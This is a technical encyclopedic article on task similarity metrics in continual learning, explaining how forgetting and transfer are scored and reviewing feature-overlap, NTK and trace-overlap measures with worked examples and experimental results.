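# Task similarity metrics and how well they predict transfer and forgetting in neural networks

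## Tasks, forgetting and transfer, and how they are scored

A task similarity metric is a number that expresses how alike two learning tasks are. Researchers want such metrics mainly for continual learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks in sequence, usually without access to data from earlier tasks. Here, a task is a set of inputs and the outputs the network should give for them, learned in one stretch of training. The word has other senses in the literature, so *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) mostly avoids it. After learning task A, a network may learn task B more easily (positive transfer) or less easily (negative transfer) than it otherwise would. Training on B may also worsen the network's performance on A, which is called forgetting. Both transfer and forgetting depend on how A and B relate, so anyone who could measure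 that relation in advance could predict where each will occur.

Forgetting in neural networks is much more severe than people first expected. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks, but they do not (recounted in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the single-digit addition problems involving one, then started on those involving two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. They called the effect catastrophic because people forget far less.

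### Features, readout and why B can damage A

A network can be divided into two parts. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x). The final layer, the readout, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, giving the output w · φ(x). For a photograph, some features might respond to fur or to straight edges, and the readout combines them to classify the photograph as "cat" or "car".

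Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. Suppose for simplicity that only the readout learns. One step on an example b from task B adds η · e · φ(b) to the weights, where η is the step size, e is the error on b (the target minus the output), and φ(b) is the feature vector of b. The output on an example a from task A then changes by η · e · φ(a) · φ(b). Training on b therefore disturbs the output on a in proportion to both the error on b and the overlap between the features of a and b.

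For example, let φ(a) = (1, 0), φ(b) = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0). The network outputs 1 for a, which is correct, and 0.6 for b. If the target for b is 0, a full correction (η = 1) changes w to (0.64, −0.48), and the output for a drops from 1 to 0.64. If the target for b were 0.6, w would not change. If φ(b) were (0, 1), the output for a would stay at 1 whatever the target for b. The drop cannot be detected from task B's data alone. Nor is it explained by a lack of capacity, since, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together.

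The example also shows why the single word "similar" is too imprecise. Feature similarity is how far the features of two tasks overlap, though papers define it in different ways. Readout similarity is how alike the tasks are in the mapping from features, or from hidden causes, to outputs. Rule similarity is how far the two learned input-output rules agree on the features they share. For example, one task might be to predict a house's price from its size and age, and another to predict its heating bill from the same two facts. The features overlap completely, but the rules agree only about size. A bigger house has a higher price and a higher heating bill, while an older house may sell for less and cost more to heat. If both data sets also list the colour of the front door, the colour adds to the overlap even though it affects neither answer. Relevant-feature similarity excludes it by counting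 overlap only along features the answers depend on. The conflict between the tasks is relevant-feature similarity minus rule similarity.

### Heads, teachers and training regimes

How training on task B can harm performance on task A depends on the output layer. A single-head network has one output layer for all tasks. A multi-head network has separate output units for each task and must be given the task's identity at test time. In Split MNIST, a common benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, a multi-head network only has to choose between the two digits in the given pair, such as 0 and 1. A single-head network isn't given the pair and may have to choose among all ten digits. In a multi-head network, training on B doesn't change the readout for A, so all the harm to A comes from changes in the features that the readout uses. In a single-head network, training on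 B can also overwrite the readout.

Experimenters can't directly set how similar real data sets are, so theorists build artificial tasks whose similarity they can control. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) uses random numbers as inputs. A fixed two-layer network (the teacher) supplies the correct answers, and another network (the student) learns to reproduce them. Each of two teachers defines a task, and the experimenter sets the tasks' similarity by choosing how much the teachers' weights overlap. Partway through training, the student switches teachers, keeping its feature weights but getting a new head. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training when the inputs have very many dimensions, and these closely matched a simulation with 10,000 input dimensions. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity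 for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) uses a linear student, which is simple enough to give short formulas for transfer and retention.

The distinction between lazy and rich training also matters throughout. In lazy training, the hidden features barely change from their starting values and the network behaves almost like a linear model, while in rich training the features change substantially. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, move between the two by changing a single scaling factor on the network's output. Training is lazy when the factor is near 0 and rich when it is 1. The split is coarse because "rich" covers quite different ways of learning features, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) cautions.

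### Scoring forgetting

Researchers score forgetting in several ways, which can give different results for the same network. The invented numbers below describe a single-head network on two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Task A has 100 test examples. A procedure further down explains the "refitted readout" column.

| Network | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on A, refitted readout | Accuracy on B |
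|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | – | 50% |
| After A | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| After A, then B | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Trained on B only | – | – | 88% |

The simplest score is the rise in error on A after the switch to B, which is 25 points here. Lee and colleagues use this score with squared error in place of accuracy. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) reverses the sign and averages over all earlier tasks to get backward transfer. A variant by Chaudhry and colleagues, described in *CLEVA-Compass* (2021), subtracts the current accuracy on A from the best the network ever reached on it. With two tasks this usually gives the same result, but in a longer sequence the result can differ if a task in between improved accuracy on A.

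A raw drop depends on how well the network learned A to begin with, since a network that learned little can't forget much. Graldi and colleagues therefore use the relative drop, here 25 out of 90, or 28%. Forgetting can depend heavily on the amount of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The average backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through each task's data, −0.25 with two, and −0.40 with five. The tasks were the same each time, so any similarity measure computed from the data alone would have been the same too. Such a measure might still rank pairs of tasks correctly, but it could not by itself have predicted the size of the loss.

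Hiratani instead measures retention, which is the error on A before any training minus the error on A after training on B. The network in the table retains 15 of the 40 points it gained. A negative score means that the network does worse on A than it did before any training. Rise in error and retention can rank networks differently. A network that reached only 70% accuracy on A and ended at 65% forgot 5 points, compared with 25 for the network in the table, but both retained 15. In Hiratani's model, the student masters A completely, so forgetting is 1 minus retention and the two measures give the same ranking.

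In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) measure forgetting of task A without using the correct answers. They add up the squared differences between the network's outputs on A's test inputs after training on A and after training on B, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. This score can't be calculated from accuracy figures, but those figures do limit how many answers could have changed between right and wrong. If the network goes from 90 to 65 correct out of 100, between 25 and 45 answers changed. At least 25 went from right to wrong, and up to ten more may have done so if as many of the ten original mistakes were corrected. Even if accuracy stays at 90%, up to twenty answers may have changed.

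That choice makes the mathematics tractable, because in lazy training the change in outputs is a linear function of the change in weights, but it is hard to accept as a definition of forgetting. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a learner can change its beliefs for good reason without forgetting anything. They also object to accuracy scores, because gains that B brings to A can offset losses. They define forgetting as a loss of self-consistency in the learner's predictions about future data. Under this definition, exact Bayesian updating forgets nothing, even though it constantly revises beliefs.

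All of these scores are computed from the network's output. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) test whether the features still hold the information. They freeze the features, fit a new linear readout on A's training data (a linear probe), and measure its accuracy. The two measures can differ because, for example, shuffling the order of the features that feed A's head would make accuracy collapse without losing any information. In the table the probe loses 4 points while the output loses 25, and real gaps can be similar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into two tasks, a standard image network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while probe accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, first-task accuracy fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, and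 a new readout brought it back to 64.8%, so most of that forgetting was a mismatch between features and readout. The probe needs A's data, which a continual learner usually no longer has.

### Scoring transfer

Transfer scores diverge even more, and can disagree about whether A helped at all.

One way to measure transfer is to take the network's accuracy on B before any training on B and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. In the table that is 60 − 50, or +10 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call this forward transfer, and Hiratani does the same with errors. The measure makes little sense for a multi-head network, whose head for B is still random at that point. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, avoid this problem by freezing the features learned so far and fitting a temporary readout on a few examples of each class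 in B. They also chose this approach because methods that protect A often restrain the updates on B, so accuracy after training on B reflects both what A contributed and how much the restraint hindered learning. With the temporary readout, methods that forgot less generally also transferred better.

Lee and colleagues define transfer as the fall in error on B since the switch. For the table's network that is 25 points, as accuracy rises from 60% to 85%. This includes everything the network learned from B itself, so a network with no head start, rising from 50% to the same 85%, would score higher, at 35 points. Lee and colleagues mention comparing with a student trained directly on B, but don't use this method because the result would also depend on choices such as that student's starting weights.

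Others do make that comparison. To capture faster learning, *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, takes the average success rate over the whole course of training on B and compares it with the average for a network that starts from scratch:

transfer = (average after A − average from scratch) / (1 − average from scratch)

If the averages are 0.80 and 0.75, transfer is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, or a fifth of the possible improvement. A stricter comparison uses accuracy after training on B ends. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) subtracts the accuracy of an independent network trained only on the new task, which in the table gives 85 − 88, or −3 points. On the image benchmark Split CIFAR, this score was 6.1 points for the paper's proposed method and 0.17 for an older one, so the learning method affects it too.

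The network in the table has a positive head start, may well have learned faster, and still ends up worse than if it had never seen A. A claim that similar tasks transfer well therefore means little unless the score is specified. Redrawing the boundaries between tasks also changes the scores, as Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*.

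### What it takes to predict

A similarity measure can correlate with forgetting or transfer without predicting either. To predict them, it must be computable before training on B begins. Some measures that meet this requirement need only the two data sets. Others need the network as trained on A, for instance to compare its features on A's inputs and B's inputs. A measure of how far the features moved during training on B may help explain forgetting but can't predict it. The formula that Doan and colleagues derive for lazy training meets the requirement when there are two tasks. Apart from training settings, it depends on A's features, their overlap with B's, and the network's remaining error on B after training on A, all of which can be computed before the first update on B.

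A similarity metric also has to work on task pairs that weren't used to choose or fit it. If similarity is measured at a dozen layers for ten task pairs, the scores from at least one layer are likely to correlate well with forgetting by chance. A fair test is to fix the formula first and then try it on new pairs, preferably with new networks too.

A similarity metric also has to beat simple baselines, such as always guessing the average or going by the size of the model. Transferability scores, which are meant to rank how well pretrained models will do on a new task without fully training them, have failed this test. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) checked six such scores on the field's commonly used benchmark, with eleven image models. They compared each score's ranking with the true one using a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for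 a perfect match and around 0 for no relation. The best score, LogME, averaged 0.57 over six data sets. A fixed list with the biggest models near the top, the same for every task, averaged 0.91. When Singh and colleagues removed the oversized models, leaving seven of more similar size, all the transferability scores fell below 0.6 on four of the six data sets.

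## Feature similarity: how far two tasks' inputs overlap inside a network

Feature overlap is the natural first candidate for predicting forgetting, because feature overlap and the error on the new input together determine how much a training step changes an old answer.

### One input per task

The smallest case has one training example per task and can be worked out by hand. A linear model starts with zero weights. Task A is a feature vector a with label y1, and task B is a feature vector b with label y2. Both vectors have length 1, and each label is +1 or −1. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, c = a · b, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

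Fitting A means finding weights w with w · a = y1. Gradient descent changes the weights no more than it has to, and from a start of zero it arrives at w = y1a. The output on b is now y1c, which leaves an error of y2 − y1c. Training on B removes this error, again with the smallest possible change, by adding (y2 − y1c)b to the weights. That shifts the output on a by c(y2 − y1c). The output on a was exactly right before, so its squared error is now

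c²(y2 − y1c)²

The part in brackets is the error on B after training on A but before training on B. Forgetting is therefore the squared overlap times the square of this error. The squared error also measures transfer. It is 1 on either task for an untrained model, so a value below 1 on B means that learning A reduced the error on B, and a value above 1 means that it increased the error.

| Overlap c | Labels | Squared error on B after learning A | Squared error on A after learning B |
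|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | equal | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | opposite | 2.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.9 | equal | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| 0.9 | opposite | 3.61 | 2.92 |
| 1 | equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | opposite | 4 | 4 |

With equal labels, forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when c = 0.5, then shrinks as c increases because a model that has learned A already answers B almost correctly. With opposite labels, forgetting keeps growing with c, and above c ≈ 0.62 the model does worse on A than it did before any training. Forgetting requires overlap, but the amount also depends on whether the labels agree. At c = 0.9, it is 361 times greater with opposite labels than with equal labels, even though the inputs are the same.

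More overlap means more forgetting on average when the two tasks' labels are unrelated, but this rule fails when the labels agree. If the labels were coin flips, they would be equal as often as opposite, and average forgetting would be c²(1 + c²), which rises steadily from 0.31 at c = 0.5 to 1.47 at c = 0.9.

Most of this damage is avoidable in principle. Even with opposite labels at c = 0.9, some set of weights fits both examples, and a model trained on the two together would find it. The tasks contradict each other only at c = 1, where one input carries two different labels. The best compromise there is an output of 0, with a squared error of 1 on each task, or 2 in total. Learning A and then B gives an error of 4 on A and 0 on B, twice that total. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) proves more generally that, for a linear readout on frozen features, a single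 readout has unavoidable error only where two tasks share a feature direction and disagree on it. The damage from learning in sequence was also exactly twice the unavoidable minimum in Störk's simulated tasks.

### From single inputs to subspaces

Real tasks have thousands of inputs, so one cosine can't describe how two tasks overlap. The usual approach is to look at the subspace that each task's feature vectors span, which is every vector you can build by scaling them and adding them up. If a network has three features and task A's examples use only the first two, A's subspace is a plane in three-dimensional space.

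Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in A's subspace and any direction in B's. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has none left. For example, suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span A's subspace, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span B's. Both subspaces contain (1, 0, 0), so the first angle is 0°. The remaining directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, so the second angle is about 53°. In general, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the matrix of dot products between perpendicular unit vectors spanning A's subspace and those spanning B's.

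Two tasks now have a list of overlaps, which researchers condense into one number in different ways. Some take the largest cosine, which is 1 in this example. Störk averages the squared cosines, which gives (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The same pair of tasks is completely or moderately similar depending on the measure, so figures from different papers are comparable only if their definitions match.

A subspace also doesn't record how much a task's features vary along each direction, so a single unusual photograph can add a dimension to it. Once both tasks have at least as many varied examples as the network has features, both subspaces fill the whole feature space and every angle between them is zero. Researchers therefore usually keep only the few directions along which a task's features vary most, or use a small sample of examples.

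### The NTK overlap matrix

When every weight in the network can change, not just those in the readout, the gradient replaces the feature vector. The gradient for an input lists how much the output would change per small change in each weight. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other, just as φ(a) · φ(b) did for the readout. In lazy training the gradients barely change, so the arithmetic for linear models also applies to the whole network.

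Doan and colleagues use this to write down the forgetting of task A exactly. They stack the gradients for A's inputs into a matrix and factor it by singular value decomposition into U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ. V_A holds the directions that A's gradients span, Σ_A holds the strength of each direction, and U_A records how each example mixes them. They do the same for B. The NTK overlap matrix is O = V_Aᵀ V_B, the matrix of dot products between A's directions and B's, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. For two tasks, their theorem reads

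forgetting of A = ‖ U_A Σ_A O M r ‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and forgetting is, as before, the summed squared change in A's outputs. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

| Factor | What it contributes | Value with one unit input per task |
|---|---|---|
| r | the residual: B's labels minus the outputs of the network trained on A | y2 − y1c |
| M | turns the residual into a weight change along each of B's directions | 1 |
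| O | picks out the part of that change that lies along A's directions | c |
| Σ_A | scales it by how strongly A's inputs use those directions | 1 |
| U_A | converts the result into output changes on A's individual examples | 1 |

The right-hand column multiplies out to c(y2 − y1c), whose square is the formula for the smallest case.

For a direction of strength s, M multiplies the residual by s/(s² + λ), where λ is the size of a penalty on moving the weights. Without the penalty, this factor is 1/s, so correcting an error along a direction that is weak in B's inputs, with strength 0.1, takes ten times the weight change needed at strength 1. A feature that is weak in B's inputs can therefore do a lot of damage to task A if A relies on it heavily.

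In a longer sequence, each later task adds its own term and the sum is squared, so a third task can undo some of the drift the second one caused.

From the theorem, Doan and colleagues derive a simpler upper limit:

forgetting of A ≤ σ² · cos²θ · ‖ M r ‖²

Here σ is the strength of A's strongest direction and θ is the smallest principal angle. For more than two tasks, the paper adds up one such term per later task, but this sum can be smaller than the squared drift. If two later tasks each push an output on A by 1 in the same direction, the squared drift is 4, while the two terms may add up to only 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks makes the bound hold.

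### Does forgetting grow as tasks align?

With everything else fixed, Doan and colleagues' bound on forgetting grows with cos²θ, and they conclude that forgetting gets worse as two tasks align. But when labels agree, more overlap also means a smaller residual, and with a residual of zero there is no forgetting at any overlap, as they note. The bound also depends only on the smallest principal angle. In the three-dimensional example above, the two tasks share one direction completely, so cos²θ is 1. If they agree along that direction, and everything B still has to correct lies along the other one, at 53°, forgetting is only 36% of the bound when all the strengths are equal.

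Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study linear models in which one set of weights solves both tasks. They prove that learning B causes no forgetting of A, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is either 0° or 90°. Forgetting is therefore zero when the tasks overlap completely or not at all, and after one pass through the two tasks, worst-case forgetting is highest at intermediate angles. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier bound being loose.

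Evron and colleagues assume that the weights solving all the tasks have a length of at most 1, and such weights can't give very different answers to very similar inputs. Two unit-length inputs with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so their labels can differ by at most 0.45, whereas +1 and −1 differ by 2. The smallest weights that fit opposite labels at that overlap have a squared length of 20, compared with 1.05 for equal labels. The assumption therefore excludes the cases where overlap does the most harm. It suits their motivating example, a pedestrian detector for cars that trains in one country after another, because a pedestrian looks much the same everywhere and always has the same correct label. When tasks assign new labels to familiar inputs, the assumption is much less suitable.

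The experiments by Doan and colleagues are also less clear-cut than their conclusion. They trained small networks on two sequences of fifteen tasks made from handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each task turns the digits by a further 5°. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed random order, which destroys most of the common structure and makes the overlap far smaller. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 29.57 points on the rotated digits and 14.88 on the shuffled ones. They predicted more forgetting where overlap is greater, but this result compares only two benchmarks, which differ in more than overlap. The NTK also drifted steadily over the tasks on both benchmarks, although the theorem assumes that it stays constant.

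Within Rotated MNIST, the pattern is reversed, and the network remembered the most similar task best. At the end of the sequence, it scored 93.28% on the task 5° away from the last one and 25.55% on the task 70° away. Part of this gap is due to age, because the network learned the 70° task first and then trained on fourteen more. Permuted MNIST gives a rough idea of how much age matters, since no shuffle is systematically closer to the last one than any other. There, the network finished at 89.73% on the second-newest task and 56.88% on the oldest, a gap of 33 points compared with 68 for the rotated digits. Rotation probably accounts for much of the difference. A 7 turned by 5° is still a 7, so neighbouring tasks resemble the equal-label rows of the first table, where strong overlap does almost no harm.

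Doan and colleagues also plot the loss of accuracy on the first rotated task against the largest singular value of its overlap matrix with the fifteenth. Lower values go with smaller losses, but the pair of tasks stays the same and the training method appears to be what varies. One of the methods, orthogonal gradient descent, stores gradients from old tasks and subtracts from each new update the part that lies along them. On Rotated MNIST it cut average forgetting from 29.57 points to 16.52, and a variant that stores the principal directions of those gradients cut it to 11.67. Since removing the overlap prevents much of the forgetting, this is good evidence that the overlap contributes to it, but it doesn't show that networks forget more when tasks are more similar.

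Removing the overlap also removes transfer. Störk trained a readout on frozen random features for five rotations of a smaller digit set. Ordinary training caused 16 points of forgetting and ended with an average accuracy of 71.4%. Projecting every update away from the old tasks eliminated forgetting, but average accuracy fell to 68.4%. A third method protected only the old tasks whose overlap with the new one was below 0.65 and let the new task share directions with the rest. It reached 77.1%, also with almost no forgetting. This rule assumes that tasks with high overlap agree, which is reasonable for rotated digits because they keep their labels.

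### Overlap as a predictor on its own

If forgetting depends on both overlap and residual, overlap alone should rank task pairs well only when their residuals are similar. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) partly tests this. It starts from essentially the same formula as Doan and colleagues but omits the final squaring, so the formula predicts the change in each output on A. On Split MNIST and on CIFAR-10 split in the same way, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99.

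They then dropped the residual and kept only the overall size of the NTK between A's inputs and B's, computed after training on A and before training on B. Across the ten task pairs of Split MNIST, with three training runs each, this number had a rank correlation of 0.88 with forgetting. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.053).

The strong Split MNIST result probably overstates how good the measure is. If all tasks share one output layer, as in the main experiments, each new task trains the network to output the new digits and never the old ones. Every pair of tasks then conflicts in roughly the same way, as in the opposite-label rows of the first table, where forgetting rises steadily with overlap. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 result to features that change more during training. They may be right, but their full formula still predicted the right direction there,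 so the missing residual could be equally responsible. These figures are cosines, which don't measure the size of the change, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A control experiment on Split MNIST shows how much the residual affects which answers change. Hidekel and Raviv kept the kernels but replaced the real residual with a random one of the same size. With the real residual, 78% of the squared change in A's outputs lay along one of 500 directions. With the random one, the strongest direction held about 1%, and the change spread over the equivalent of 123 directions.

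Low-rank adaptation keeps a pretrained network's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) reports that forgetting in this setting rises as the tasks' subspaces move apart, the opposite direction from the bound by Doan and colleagues. Steele measured the smallest principal angle θ between the gradients that two tasks produce during training, and fitted forgetting as 1.93 sin²θ − 0.07. On synthetic tasks with preset angles, sin²θ had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting.

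The evidence from real data is much weaker. For task pairs from CIFAR-100, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so pairs with more overlap tended to forget more. Steele's explanation is that tasks with similar pretrained features are easier to transfer between and therefore forget less, but that would produce a positive correlation. When Steele analysed the layers separately, six out of seven showed the relation the law predicts. But there were only eight to ten task pairs, and Steele estimates that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs is compatible with anything from −0.2 to 0.9. The proof doesn't resolve the question either. Its second-to-last line gives a bound that shrinks as the angle grows, but the last line replaces it, without justification, with one that increases. The angle also can't be measured before the network learns B, because it depends on gradients from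 training on both tasks.

Forgetting is also harder to predict in deep networks because their features change during training. For frozen features, Störk shows that forgetting is exactly half the average squared change that the weight update causes in the outputs on A's inputs. This formula requires the actual update, so it can only explain forgetting after the network has learned B. It also works well only when the features stay roughly fixed. Its correlation with measured forgetting was 0.999 on frozen features and about 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks that trained all their weights, but only 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. Störk restored a correlation of 1.00 by averaging the curvature of A's error along the line from the old weights to the new ones, which also requires the network to have finished learning B. An overlap computed before learning B doesn't use the update, so it is unlikely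 to do better than the original formula in deeper networks.

Overlap also predicts forgetting poorly when the network's features are frozen. Störk trained one shared linear readout on a fixed pretrained image network for several sequences of tasks. One sequence divided ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, into ten tasks with twenty classes each. Another used CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into twenty broad groups. Its five tasks shared the same twenty group labels but used different classes from each group, so a network might learn "flowers" from roses and then from tulips. The overlaps between tasks were almost the same, at 0.51 to 0.65 for ImageNet-R and 0.52 to 0.61 for CIFAR-100, but forgetting under ordinary training was 1.4 points on ImageNet-R and 23.7 on CIFAR-100.

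The data sets and the number of tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The most likely reason for the gap is still that each ImageNet-R task had its own output classes, whereas every CIFAR-100 task reused the same twenty outputs for new kinds of image. A measure that compares only the inputs can't capture that difference.

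## Similarity as one scale: when tasks of middling similarity interfere most

Some researchers rank task pairs on a single scale from "the same task" to "an unrelated task". Inputs and answers usually change together along this scale. Forgetting should be low at both ends, where learning B requires either no corrections or corrections that hardly affect A's features. It should be worst somewhere in between, as it is in the smallest case, where each task has one input and the labels are equal. Lee, Goldt and Saxe found the same pattern in teacher-student networks in 2021.

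### Image classifiers: similar tasks that protect and similar tasks that harm

The best-known evidence from image networks comes from Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on pairs of tasks from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six animals and four vehicles. In one experiment, the networks first learned to tell ships from trucks, then learned either planes versus cars or cats versus horses. The networks forgot the first task less after learning the other vehicles than after learning the animals. Likewise, networks that first learned cats versus horses forgot that task less after learning deer versus dogs than after learning ships versus trucks.

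A small change to the design reversed the pattern. A now had four classes (deer, dog, ship and truck), and B was planes versus cars. The networks lost more accuracy on ships and trucks than on deer and dogs, so forgetting was greatest for the classes most like B. The one exception was trucks in VGG, where accuracy fell more when B consisted of animals.

The reversed pattern also appeared with the broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, called superclasses. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) describe one such test in full in an earlier version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The network sorted images into six superclasses, three of animals and three of objects. Task B changed the contents of only two. The medium mammals went from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons, and the small mammals from hamsters and mice to shrews and squirrels. Of the four unchanged superclasses, accuracy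 fell most for the only one made up of animals, large carnivores (bears and leopards).

Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Task A had ten animal classes, ten classes of artefacts (man-made objects), or ten of each. Task B had ten new classes, either all animals or all artefacts.

| Task A | Task B | Drop on A's animals (points) | Drop on A's artefacts (points) |
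|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | New animals | 8.9 ± 2.6 | – |
| Animals | Artefacts | 18.3 ± 4.8 | – |
| Artefacts | New artefacts | – | 28.8 ± 1.9 |
| Artefacts | Animals | – | 37.2 ± 2.9 |
| Both | New animals | 17.5 ± 1.9 | 15.3 ± 2.3 |
| Both | New artefacts | 20.6 ± 3.1 | 23.3 ± 2.9 |

When A contained one kind of class, a similar B did eight to nine points less damage than a dissimilar one. When A contained both kinds, Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that similar classes were forgotten more, because in each of the last two rows the kind that B belongs to has the larger drop. But those differences are under three points, about the size of the uncertainties, and the conclusion depends on comparing along the rows. If the last two rows are compared down the columns, as the first four are, artefacts lost more after new artefacts than after animals (23.3 against 15.3), but animals lost slightly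 less after new animals than after artefacts (17.5 against 20.6). The reversal on ImageNet is therefore clear only for artefacts.

### Similarity depends on what the network has learned

Ramasesh and colleagues explain the puzzle by measuring similarity inside the network. A network that has learned only to tell ships from trucks has never had to separate vehicles from animals, so it represents cats and planes in much the same way. Both versions of B are then very similar to A, and the slightly less similar one does more harm. A network that has learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together has had to separate animals from vehicles. An animal task is now dissimilar enough from its ship and truck classes to do them little harm, while a vehicle task has the middling similarity that does the most.

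Their measure, trace overlap, starts from the dot products between the feature vectors of A's inputs and those of B's. It squares these dot products and adds them up, then divides by the geometric mean of the same sum taken within A and within B:

trace overlap = Σ(φ(a) · φ(b))² / √[Σ(φ(a) · φ(a′))² × Σ(φ(b) · φ(b′))²]

Here a and a′ run over A's inputs, and b and b′ over B's. If each task has one unit-length input, the result is the squared cosine c². Computing trace overlap requires both sets of inputs and the network after training on A, but no labels and no training on B.

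One of their experiments shows why it matters that the measure depends on the network. They trained networks to distinguish planes from cars, and then deer from dogs. For some networks, the first task also included a third category, "other", containing images from classes in neither task. This lowered the trace overlap between the tasks and reduced forgetting in all three types of network. A measure computed only from the images of planes, cars, deer and dogs would have been the same with or without the third category.

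The theory behind the explanation is simpler than the networks. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that the later layers cause most of the forgetting. They could freeze the early layers during training on B with little loss of accuracy on B, and restoring the late layers to their earlier weights recovered much more of A than restoring the early ones. Their model therefore freezes all the features after A and trains only the readout on B. Each step then changes the output on an old input by the errors on B's examples, weighted by feature overlap, just as in the one-example arithmetic for a readout. It follows that

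change in output on a ≤ step size × length of the list of overlaps with a × length of the list of errors on B

This limit guarantees low forgetting when overlap is low. Forgetting is also low if B's data are identical to A's, as stated in the 2020 version. The theory therefore establishes that the curve is low at both ends, but not where it peaks, which makes the explanation hard to test on the original puzzle. If the peak may lie anywhere, the explanation fits whether similar tasks do more harm or less, because the tasks could be on either side of the peak.

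Smaller starting errors on the more similar task don't obviously explain the first design's result either. Ramasesh and colleagues took networks trained on ships versus trucks and compared their errors on planes and cars with their errors on cats and horses. Neither the average error nor its spread differed clearly between the vehicles and the animals. The errors could still be distributed differently over individual images, which would matter because only errors along directions that task A uses harm performance on it.

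To trace the whole curve, they created tasks that vary smoothly using mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. Task B became a mixture of a new task and the old one, and trace overlap changed steadily with the proportions. Accuracy on A fell furthest when the mixing fraction was about 0.1 to 0.2. The graph's caption and the formula in the text define this fraction in opposite directions, so task B was either mostly new data with a little old, or the reverse. Either way, the "intermediate" similarity that caused the most forgetting was close to one end of the scale rather than halfway along it.

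Blending also confounds similarity with rehearsal. Adding more of A to the mixture makes B more similar to A, but it also makes the network rehearse A, because faint versions of the old images appear with their old labels. Rehearsal reduces forgetting whatever the similarity. In a different experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the overlap. They froze a small network's features after it had learned cars versus planes, then rotated the features of the cat and horse images in task B away from those of task A. The labels stayed the same, and large rotations reduced forgetting. Because no old data was mixed in, this supports the claim that unrelated tasks interfere less without the rehearsal confound.

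### Reusing hidden units instead of activating idle ones

The frozen-feature model doesn't cover networks whose features can change. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a mechanism for that case. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that people whose only tool is a hammer tend to treat everything as a nail.

Their simplest example is a teacher-student model in which each task is defined by a teacher with one hidden unit. The student has two hidden units and a separate head for each task. Similarity, V, is the overlap between the teachers' hidden weights, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The inputs for both tasks are random and come from the same distribution. The student can learn both tasks perfectly by keeping one hidden unit for each teacher.

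While learning A, the student devotes one unit almost entirely to the first teacher, and the other stays close to zero. What happens next depends on V:

- **V = 1.** The specialised unit moves briefly and then returns to its old position. The idle unit remains mostly idle, and A survives.
- **V = 0.** The specialised unit barely moves. The idle unit grows and takes on the second teacher, and A again survives.
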